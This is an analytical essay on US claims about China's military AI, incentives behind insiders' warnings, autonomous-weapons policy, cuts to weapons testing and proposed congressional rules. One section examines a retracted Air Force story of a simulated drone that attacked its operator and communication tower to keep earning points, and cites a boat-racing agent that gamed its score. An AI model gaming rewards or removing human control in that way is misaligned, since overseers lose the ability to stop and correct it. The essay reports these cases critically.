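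Chaillan's stake is harder to judge than Griffin's. He had given up his job and was embarrassing his former employer, which makes him more credible. But according to Verdict, he was also the founder of Prevent Breach, a cybersecurity company that sold to federal agencies. DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) reported that in the same interview he compared cyber defenses in some government departments to a kindergarten. This criticism matched what his company was selling. Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, called Chaillan's assessment "absolutely not true". Iyer also had a stake, because he was defending his own department's work, and he offered no more evidence about the PLA than Chaillan did.

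### The commission's conflicts of interest

Critics of the NSCAI objected that people who sold AI were advising the government to buy more of it. Schmidt, who led the commission, still held a large stake in Google's parent company, and the other members included senior executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose those four companies to share cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion. Two months earlier, CNBC had reported that Schmidt invested in AI startups while he led the commission, and that venture funds he helped finance made dozens more such investments. His disclosures to the government were not public. The commission had also tried to work largely in private, until a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled that it had to release records and open its meetings.

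Schmidt's spokesperson answered that he had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any. A better defense is that the people who understood AI in 2018 mostly worked for companies that sold it, so a panel without them would have known less. Members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries, not Schmidt, chose the commissioners. The commissioners also said things that didn't help sales, including a chapter of the report on the dangers of autonomous weapons and a warning that existing ways of testing military systems were inadequate for AI.

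The defense works better against the charge of corruption than against the charge of bias. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google competed for shares of the same budget, but all of them could hope to see it grow, like the armed services in Friedman's account. The commissioners' agreement that America was unprepared is therefore weak evidence. Their warning about testing deserves more weight, because more testing would have slowed their own companies' sales.

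The industry's stake has grown since. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) names Meta, xAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI among the technology companies with defense contracts. All of them could gain if people believe that China is close behind or ahead.

### The skeptics' best arguments

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official working at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argued that there was no AI arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two rivals of roughly equal strength each increase military spending by more than 10% a year, and sometimes by as much as 25%, in response to each other. Normal growth is about 4% to 5% a year after inflation. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5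 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

Scharre's figure undercuts a lot of the rhetoric, but it doesn't quite meet Wallace's test, which concerns growth, because a small program can still be growing very fast. At 25% annual growth, the $5 billion would take about twelve years to reach a tenth of a $700 billion budget, and a skeptic could call it small for most of that time. Low spending is also weaker evidence about software than about battleships, because copying a program costs almost nothing. The figure covers one year and one country, and it came well before the Pentagon's much larger requests for drones in 2026. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at about 1% of the defense budget and described an "adoption competition" instead of an arms race.

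The 2022 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on mistaken races answered claims of an "AI gap" more directly, arguing that the United States and its allies dominated the supply of advanced chips, the most influential research and the market for talent. It noted that more than 85% of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intended to stay and did. The argument about chips has held up well, but the one about research and talent has held up less well because Chinese companies have still narrowed the gap in models.

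Jack Shanahan, who led both Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as an Air Force general, is probably the most persuasive skeptic. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023), he told a Senate forum that he firmly dismissed any notion that the United States had "lost" to China, because the PLA was having similar trouble getting AI out of pilot projects and into wide use. In the same testimony he asked Congress to increase AI funding substantially, a request that would have been easier to justify if he had said China was winning. CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025) presented him as still challenging talk of an AI arms race in July 2025.

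Critics of the Pentagon often compare these claims to the bomber and missile gaps. *The Bunker*, published by POGO, a watchdog group that campaigns against military waste, makes the comparison while accepting that China is a serious threat. The comparison fits some claims better than others. In 1960 analysts were forecasting hundreds of Soviet missiles and had not found one outside the test ranges. Nobody doubts that China builds drones in great numbers, and anyone with enough hardware can download a leading Chinese AI model and test it. The comparison fits best when officials treat what China could do as a forecast of what its army will do, as analysts once did with what Soviet factories could produce.

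### The case for taking the warnings seriously

American officials have underestimated Chinese weapons before. In July 2009 Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, said that China was projected to have no fifth-generation fighters, the most advanced kind, by 2020. China's first, the J-20, flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017. Gates had been trying to end production of the American F-22, and a low forecast supported his case.

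In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads and would at least double that number within ten years. By 2023 its estimate was more than 500. In the summer of 2021 China tested hypersonic missiles that reportedly surprised US intelligence officials, although one missed its target by about two dozen miles. Chaillan told Fox News that the launch showed the importance of AI, but a fast missile that is hard to track is weak evidence of how good a country's software is.

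These cases are a good reason not to assume that every estimate of China is too high. They are weaker evidence that the AI estimates are too low, because they involve hardware and were collected after the surprises. Nobody seems to have checked official forecasts about China against outcomes, as Wohlstetter did for the Soviet Union.

Drone displays have also caused alarm. In December 2017 the Chinese company EHang flew 1,180 drones over Guangzhou, and a defense analyst cited the show at the conference where Griffin spoke. A display like this shows that a company can build and coordinate many cheap drones, but each drone normally follows a flight path set in advance and doesn't have to find anything or react to an enemy. A Chinese state company's flight of 119 fixed-wing drones in June 2017 was closer to a military swarm.

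In September 2025 China paraded several models of drone meant to fly into battle alongside fighter jets. OODA Loop's *Mutually Automated Destruction* carried a press report in which three unnamed officials said that Pentagon officials had concluded the American program was lagging. Those Pentagon officials may also have had secret evidence. A parade alone would have been a poor basis for the conclusion, as the ten Bison bombers flown over Moscow in 1955 showed, and even an accurate count of the drones would not have shown how well they flew themselves.

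US intelligence agencies, which have no commercial interest in selling drones, have also been worried. In their 2025 threat assessment, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. In 2026, The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* questioned whether Washington's posture matched the urgency the agencies had conveyed. The agencies' judgment about strategy is well supported, since the Chinese government published the goal itself, but having that goal doesn't show that China is ahead.

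The strongest version of the warning holds even if China's AI is no better than America's. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) argues that deterrence is weakening because American industry can't produce enough, and it lists drones among the most urgent investments for competing with Chinese mass production. *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), a Daily Caller essay from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, similarly argues that China is trying to spread AI cheaply and efficiently instead of building the best. Outsiders can check much of this by looking at factories, prices and shipments. If the warning is right, the remedy is mostly to build more motors, batteries and assembly lines, and a crash program to build smarter software wouldn't address the problem.

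### What Chinese procurement records can show

PLA units often publish requests for proposals when they want to buy something that isn't secret. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has used these records to study what the PLA wants from AI. In 2021, Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET went through more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate isn't directly comparable to Scharre's $5 billion, which counts research budgets, but it suggests that neither side was spending a large share of its budget on AI.

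CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, from February 2026, covers thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It describes a broad range of projects, with an emphasis on prototypes and short deadlines. PLA buyers also sought advanced chips designed by American companies. In March 2026, three CSET researchers drew on this work for *China's AI Arsenal*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*.

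Records like these are much better evidence than a speech. Each request has a date, a buyer and a specification, and the officer who wrote it was trying to get equipment, not to impress Americans. The records also let researchers see which uses of AI come up most often and whether interest is growing.

But a request also suggests that the unit doesn't yet have what it is asking for. The record may not show whether anyone delivered it, whether it worked, or whether soldiers used it. Public records could understate the PLA's progress, since the most sensitive programs presumably never appear in them, or overstate it, if officers have learned to put "intelligent" in a request because their leaders like the word. A Chinese analyst who read only the Pentagon's requests to industry would get an impressive but misleading picture of the American military. The CSET paper recommends continued monitoring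 for early signs of operational use, which requests can't provide.

Chinese writing about the PLA's problems helps correct claims that China is ahead. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* contrasts Chinese leaders' confidence with Chinese defense experts' doubts. One PLA general called AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake rivals, while the experts described obstacles that included poor data and difficulty testing and trusting the systems. The experts' admissions are stronger evidence than the general's boast because the experts had little to gain from making them, though an expert who wants a research grant may exaggerate a problem.

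### Four measures of who is ahead

People who say China is ahead or behind "in AI" may mean the quality of its models, its computing capacity, how far its armed forces have adopted AI, or how well its systems fight. The evidence favors China on some of these measures and not on others.

| Measure | Evidence by late 2026 | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality | Best Chinese models about two to seven months behind | United States, narrowly |
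| Computing capacity | One of China's largest AI sites has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest | United States, by a lot |
| Military adoption | Procurement requests, budgets and interviews, but no common count | Unknown |
| Combat performance | American use against Iran, and no comparable Chinese record | No comparison possible |

Analysts usually judge Chinese models by how long after an American model they reach the same test scores. The Cipher Brief reports that some assessments put this delay at three to six months for Chinese open models, and that Epoch AI, a research group, puts it at about seven. The Asia Society puts it at two or three months. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests and models, and the comparison also depends on whether it includes models that companies keep to themselves. Among models that anyone can download, China is often ahead.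 Amazon released one called Ergo in December 2026 as an American alternative, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026).

A lag of a few months matters for tasks that armed forces can do with large language models, such as planning and sorting intelligence. It matters much less for a drone that has to recognize a truck, because the drone runs a small vision program on a small chip.

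*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared the computing capacity of two data centers in November. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest and has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work. The 7% figure compares only two sites, so it doesn't measure the whole country's capacity. It also doesn't predict model quality, since Chinese models are much less far behind than that figure would imply.

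Adoption is the measure closest to what Griffin and Chaillan were worried about, and it has the worst data. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Stokes (2024) described how the PLA was using AI and what could keep it from reaching its goals. Shanahan thought the two militaries had similar difficulties. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs but the American government would be slow to use them, so China might get there later but benefit sooner. That is possible, and the budget rivalries that GAO found in the Navy are one way it could happen. But auditors have described American bureaucracy in detail, while few outsiders have seen China's, so a comparison will tend to make the American side look worse.

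The United States used AI and drones in the 2026 war with Iran, and by that summer Shanahan and others had begun to debate the results in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. The PLA has no comparable combat record. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that China hopes AI will make up for its lack of modern combat experience. Subordinates who avoid giving Xi Jinping bad news may instead leave him with a false sense of readiness, much as Russia misjudged its own forces before invading Ukraine. If so, the PLA could be dangerous even if it is well behind, because overconfident leaders may start a war they will lose.

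### Does talk of a race create one?

Some skeptics think claims of a Chinese lead do harm even when false. In their account, American alarm leads to new American programs, Chinese planners see them and speed up their own, and the Chinese response then seems to confirm the alarm. Both sides may also skip tests to save time. Shanahan warned in his testimony of a "dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion", and Scharre urged governments to stop claiming there was an arms race.

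An earlier CSET study provides some evidence for the Chinese part of the cycle. It found that Chinese experts tended to credit the US military with more advanced AI than public sources supported, and sometimes relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. The study likened their discussions to American fears of a missile gap. The experts worried, for instance, that American AI could overwhelm China's air defenses or leave China less time to respond to an attack.

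But these experts feared American strength, while Griffin and Chaillan complained of American weakness. A Chinese planner who believed Chaillan would have had a reason to relax. If the warnings provoke China, they probably do so indirectly, through the programs they help to fund. The Pentagon may do more harm by boasting about its AI than by warning that it is behind.

The timing also counts against the strongest form of the argument. China announced its goal of leading in AI nine months before Griffin spoke and four years before Chaillan did, so American talk of losing didn't start the Chinese effort, although earlier American programs may have encouraged it. In November 2024, the commission that had heard from Stokes recommended a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Two months later,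 the PLA's newspaper ran an article on AGI and warfare, translated in *PLA Daily Translation*. The theory predicts that sequence, but the newspaper had plenty of other reasons to be interested in AGI by then.

Scharre's main example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous kind of airflow. The same airflow caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The case is good evidence that a military will cut testing to save time, but it does little to show that foreign competition is the cause. The program manager blamed a funding deadline, and no rival was building a similar aircraft, so budget politics alone can be enough to make a new weapon unsafe.

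Procurement records might allow a better test of the whole argument. The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023, and CSET's collection of Chinese procurement requests runs from January 2023 to the end of 2024. If the announcement pushed China to respond, requests for drone swarms and defenses against them should have risen in the following months, and by more than requests for AI tools unrelated to drones. The war in Ukraine would also have increased Chinese interest in drones during those two years, so the strongest evidence would be requests that copied specific features of the American program.

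## Warnings about the military's own autonomous systems, 2012 to 2026

An institution that wants a weapon has a reason to play down the weapon's faults. Insiders who warn that it may fail or attack the wrong people usually hurt their own interests by doing so, which makes their warnings stronger evidence than warnings from people who gain by giving them.

The bias does not always reverse, because officials who want a replacement have a reason to exaggerate the faults of what they already own. GAO found this when it compared the belief that the B-52 was wearing out with the condition of its airframes. Saying "Our drones get lost when someone jams them" goes against the interests of a manager who is still buying those drones, but it helps the manager of the next model sell it. Listeners therefore need to know which weapon the speaker is trying to buy.

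### What Directive 3000.09 guards against

The Pentagon issued its own formal warning in November 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive aims to make "unintended engagements" less likely, meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not intend to hit. It lists possible causes of failure, including human error, problems in the interaction between operator and machine, software mistakes, lost communications, cyberattacks, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations.

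Some of these failures had already killed people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified both planes as missiles, and the crews had little time to question the classification.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept its main requirement, that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement can be met without a person approving each attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional analyst's explanation that a person must assess the situation and decide to launch the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

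Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. The directive exempts some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks.

Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to report more about the process. The fiscal 2024 defense act required the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act required annual reports through 2029. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the bill for that act called for a list of the lethal autonomous weapons that officials had reviewed but not approved. The fiscal 2026 act added a written, unclassified notice within 30 days of any waiver.

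A list of weapons the Pentagon has rejected would be unusually good evidence about its caution, since an institution that wants weapons gains little by turning them down. But officials can keep the list short by deciding that a weapon doesn't count as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

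### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that had attacked its operator. In his account, the Air Force had trained the drone in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and it earned points for each one. A human operator had the final say and sometimes told it not to attack, which kept it from earning points, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalized it for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

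The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, included the story in a written summary a few days later. Around June 1, news outlets around the world picked it up, often with headlines about a drone killing its operator in a test. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

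The story was convincing partly because an Air Force officer seemed to be speaking against his own interest by describing a frightening fault in an Air Force drone. But Hamilton's job was testing AI, so a story about the need for careful testing supported his own work. Someone telling an anecdote at a conference also risks much less than someone signing a test report.

Hamilton did not give a date or place for the simulation, name the software, or offer any observed evidence, such as a log or a recording, so outsiders had little to check. Reporters could have asked how many times the drone had done this and which unit had run the test.

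They could also have asked how the simulation worked. A simulated drone can kill its operator only if a programmer has made the operator a possible target. If the drone needs approval for each attack, killing the operator stops it from scoring. The story therefore required a simulation in which the drone could fire unless the operator objected, which is an odd design for a system with a human in charge.

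Hamilton's underlying worry is still reasonable, because programs that learn by earning points exploit badly designed scoring. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but went in circles hitting the same targets, because that earned more points than finishing. This is good evidence for his general point, but not evidence of what any Air Force drone had done.

The Air Force had an obvious stake in denying the story, so its denial alone deserved little weight. Hamilton's correction deserved more because it embarrassed him. An officer under pressure from superiors might have made the same correction, but nobody has produced the records that a real simulation would have left. Hamilton revised his claim within days, though the original story reached many more people than the correction did.

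### A supplier's refusal

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million over two years and did not object to military work in general. The January operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, used Anthropic's tool, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. But the company insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

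Anthropic argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they had no plans for either use that Anthropic had forbidden, that the law and department policies already set limits, and that a vendor should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to other defense contractors. Common Dreams, a progressive news site critical of the Pentagon, reported that the company lost its $200 million contract and faced legal battles.

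Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who wants limits on military AI, agreed with the Pentagon that a private company should not decide the rules, and she concluded that Congress should.

Losing the contract meant giving up $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $14 billion a year. The designation was potentially much more expensive, and the Pentagon had threatened it before the company refused. Anthropic also benefited from the dispute, as Claude reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps within days and the company strengthened its reputation for caution, which helps it sell products and recruit staff. Outsiders can't tell whether it gained or lost overall, and its leaders probably could not have known in advance. The refusal was more than a publicity stunt because they accepted a serious risk.

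But a warning that harms its source mainly shows that the source is sincere. Anthropic's public statement gave no error rates or test results, so its claim about reliability was hard to check. The limit on surveillance concerned what the government might do with software that worked, so it wasn't a warning about system failure. The warning about weapons applied to large models like Claude. The small vision programs that steer attack drones in Ukraine are a different technology, and a fault in one is weak evidence about the other.

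OpenAI, which had won business from the dispute, said that its own contract ruled out the same uses. This counts as some agreement from a rival, although OpenAI also needed to reassure its employees and customers.

### Can the directive govern swarms?

Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* describes a spring 2026 hearing on the Pentagon's science budget, where a Senate subcommittee discussed the directive. The administration was asking for about $55 billion for DAWG, up from $225 million. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said the rules had to grow with the spending and that "we probably lag behind" there. She worried that the Pentagon was combining autonomous munitions with AI that helps choose targets, at a pace not planned for when the directive was written.

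Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries could now do and what American forces had learned in Iran. He expected different levels of risk for different autonomous systems, such as mine-clearing machines and interceptors in space, and said the policy would have to change more often.

So a Republican senator and a Pentagon official who promotes military AI agreed that the directive was out of date, but an update can tighten or loosen the rules. On June 5 President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to produce a new version of the directive within 90 days. In a January memo on AI strategy, Hegseth had written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that a system does what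 its users intend.

Under the directive, senior officials approve each new type of weapon rather than each drone, so the size of a swarm is not in itself a problem. Difficulty is more likely to come from the variety of drones and how often their software changes. If a dozen companies each update their software every few weeks, the officials will have to decide which updates make a drone a different weapon. Drones that coordinate may also behave in ways that no test of a single drone would reveal.

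Human judgment also gets harder to exercise as the pace increases. Just Security reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, about ten times as many as it could have processed before it had the Maven targeting software. That averages one target every 86 seconds. Many people were presumably working at once, so each may have had longer, but the figure suggests how brief the review could become. The directive is a weak check here because it covers weapons, and much of this work is planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that proposals in Congress would require some governance of planning software too.

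### What testers find, and who is left to look

Warnings from inside the military have been most useful when they came with test results. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon in realistic conditions. DOT&E approves the plans for major tests and reports to Congress on whether the weapon is effective, whether troops can keep it working, and whether it would survive combat.

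One DOT&E warning concerned the Remote Multi-Mission Vehicle, a mostly submerged Navy drone that towed a sonar to search for mines. The Navy required it to average 75 hours between serious failures. In August 2015 Michael Gilmore, then DOT&E's director, warned that it was breaking down far more often and that years of work had brought no clear improvement. The following year the Navy dropped its plans to buy more. Gilmore's claim was easier to judge than Hamilton's because he compared recorded failures with a published requirement.

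According to Just Security, an early version of Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, the software's accuracy fell to 30%. These figures are too old to tell us much about the current version, but they show how testing can turn a vague worry about bad weather into a measurement.

These examples don't show how often inside warnings are right. People remember a tester's warning when a program later fails, and nobody seems to have checked the accuracy of DOT&E's warnings as a group, including those about weapons that went on to work well. The office also has an incentive to find faults, because they justify its work. But it publishes measurements that program managers can dispute, so exaggerating is risky.

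In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing rose to 45 positions by September, but the administration's fiscal 2027 budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

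GAO audited the effects and published its findings on June 30, 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* summarizes them:

- The number of programs on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for several years.
- The list included only 15 of about 110 programs in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them.
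- Staff had to judge weapons outside their own fields, and the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare.
- The reorganization abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies.
- By May the office had not sent Congress a required report on how the cuts affected testing.

The gap in electronic warfare matters a great deal for drones because jamming is one of the main reasons they fail. The fast route also matters, since the Pentagon wants drones quickly.

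Some programs left the oversight list for harmless reasons, because they had finished testing, merged or ended. GAO identified a risk that faulty weapons would reach troops but did not report a confirmed case. DOT&E's staff told GAO's auditors that the services could use the fast routes to avoid legally required tests, a warning that also supports giving DOT&E more staff. GAO has much less to gain, so its findings are more convincing than the staff's complaints alone.

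Hegseth's defense is that slow purchasing also kills people. When he announced a wider overhaul of acquisition in November 2025, he said the Pentagon would accept more risk in buying weapons "in order to decrease operational risk". Soldiers at Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba asked for counter-drone equipment and didn't get it, which is strong evidence for part of this argument. A mediocre jammer this month may save more lives than an excellent one in three years. But the argument is weaker for weapons that choose their own targets, because a jammer that fails leaves troops about as exposed as they were before, while a weapon that fails could kill them. The argument also supports speeding up tests more clearly than it supports cutting the number of testers.

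When there are fewer testers, the absence of a warning is weaker evidence that a weapon has no problem. In the earlier worked example, silence from a source with something to lose by warning lowered the estimated chance of a problem from 20% to 11%. If that source examined only half as many weapons, and listeners didn't know which half, its silence would lower the estimate only to 16%. Its warnings would be just as reliable, but there would be half as many.

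### The Senate committee's rules

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defense authorization bill with new rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The rules largely follow a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed and include substantial parts of another by Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

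The rules would turn the directive's review process into law and try to explain what human judgment requires. According to the Arms Control Association, people would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give its operators enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The committee would ban using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee would also ban using the technology to monitor or target individuals in the United States. The new rules would address both limits that Anthropic had wanted, though with different wording.

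The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, so it was not trying to stop autonomous weapons. The new command would have an interest in reporting that its machines work, which is another reason to want independent tests.

DOT&E would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The committee was giving the office more work while the administration was trying to cut most of its funding. If Congress passes the rules but accepts the cut, officials could meet the legal requirement with very little testing.

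Other senators proposed standards that would be easier to check. Slotkin's bill requires evidence that an AI system used for force makes no more errors than trained human operators. The early version of Maven would have failed a test like that. A bill from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, requires tests with a realistic civilian presence for every acquisition route, so a program could not avoid them by using the middle tier. Just Security found that the Coons and Reed bill requires rigorous testing but doesn't necessarily specify the benchmarks or who should do the evaluation.

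Congress had already ordered some broader checks in the fiscal 2026 act, but on a slow schedule. Basumallik and colleagues report that the Pentagon has until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The definition of a major system excludes those still in research. It also requires at least 500 users in the department each year, so a powerful targeting program with 50 users could escape assessment.

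The committee's rules had not become law by early December 2026. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 on taking up the bill, too few to proceed, according to Legis1, a service that tracks legislation. The House passed its own version that month by 216 to 212. In October *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, still urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the final act. In December the Jerusalem Post's *US-Israel defense, intelligence proposals likely to be dropped from NDAA* reported that negotiators had not yet released the compromise text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the rules had survived.

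### How an incident repository would help

The committee's bill would also set up a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Kelly had proposed a central one, according to the bill tracker Quiver Quantitative. The repository may be the most useful of the proposals for judging warnings, because people could check them against its records.

Outsiders often learn of failures by luck. In August 2025 Reuters reported that during a Navy test off California, one drone boat had stalled and another had crashed into it. Weeks before, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Readers can't tell whether such accidents are rare without knowing how many hours the boats had run.

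A useful entry would therefore give the date, the software version, the conditions and what the system did. The repository would also need a count of uses, so that analysts could turn incidents into rates. Several familiar warnings would then become claims that a record could support or refute:

| Warning | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| "A drone attacked its operator in a simulation" | A dated entry, with the simulation's logs |
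| "Our drones get lost under jamming" | Failures per 100 jammed flights, compared with unjammed ones |
| "The new software is safer" | Incident rates before and after the update |
| "Operators trust the machine too much" | How often they approved targets that turned out to be wrong |

Tests alone can't supply all of this information, because serious failures may be too rare to show up. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target once in every 100 engagements. It has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test engagements without a mistake. If the armed forces then used 10,000 of these drones, they could expect about 100 wrong attacks. Records from exercises and combat would reveal such a fault sooner than most test programs, and near misses would reveal it before anyone was hurt.

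A repository would also make it easier to judge the people who give warnings. If an engineer predicts that a drone will fail in snow, and the record shows that it did, the engineer's next warning deserves more attention. The record would also show how often officials were right when they said a fault was fixed.

The incentives to report are poor, however. A unit that reports every near miss will look worse than one that reports none, and a program office has money at stake. American aviation dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s by having NASA collect confidential reports, while regulators waived some penalties for pilots who reported their own unintentional violations. A military version would probably need similar protection, and someone outside the program offices would have to run it. Congress would also need unclassified summaries, like those it already requires for waivers, or only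 people with clearances could use the record to settle arguments.

Deciding what counts as an incident could be even harder. On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base in the town of Minab and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, quoted by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, blamed an old database that still listed the school as part of a military compound. Just Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error, and that by July the Pentagon had not publicly finished its investigation. If Baker is right, the targeting software may have worked as its designers intended, and a repository limited to malfunctions would omit the strike. Just Security also cites recent reporting indicating that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. A repository would be more useful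 if it also recorded such warnings, who received them, and how those people responded.

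## The 2026 drone budget and how Congress tried to check its case

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for DAWG, an office that had received about $226 million the year before. Legislators of both parties objected for months, mostly to how the Pentagon wanted to receive the money. Very few publicly asked whether the threat justified the amount.

### Replicator's missed target

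In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, said that DAWG's predecessor, Replicator, would help the United States overcome the Chinese military's advantage in mass, meaning "more ships, more missiles, more forces". The Pentagon was to field thousands of drones, cheap enough to lose, by August 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a former defense official said that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by then. A Bloomberg News report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) said the deadline passed "without any public results".

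The promise was hard to check, even though it included a number and a date, because the Pentagon released little about which drones it had chosen. It cited operational security, and Hicks said it would reveal details "at a time and place and manner of our choosing". Some members of Congress complained that they also had trouble getting information. The Pentagon sought about $1 billion for Replicator over three budget years. The best public count of what the program delivered comes from one former official.

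Replicator's missed target is weak evidence about the threat from China, because Hicks could have been right about Chinese ships and missiles even if the program was a poor answer to them. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), a commentary, blames the drones and the buying process for the miss. Some of the drones had persistent technical faults, didn't work with existing command systems, and cost too much to build in large numbers. The Pentagon also failed to get software that could direct a large swarm of different drones.

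The Congressional Research Service raised a more basic question about whether the chosen drones had enough range to be useful in the Pacific. One of them, the Switchblade 600, has a range of roughly 40 kilometers, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. It could help troops already on Taiwan, but it could not reach the island from a distant American base.

When the Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025, DAWG took over its attack drones and Hegseth's new counter-drone task force took over its defenses against drones.

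### How big was the increase?

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* put the increase at 24,070%. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is misleading because DAWG's $226 million paid for a small office, while a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new money was for "all unmanned efforts", including buying drones, maintaining them and training people to use them.

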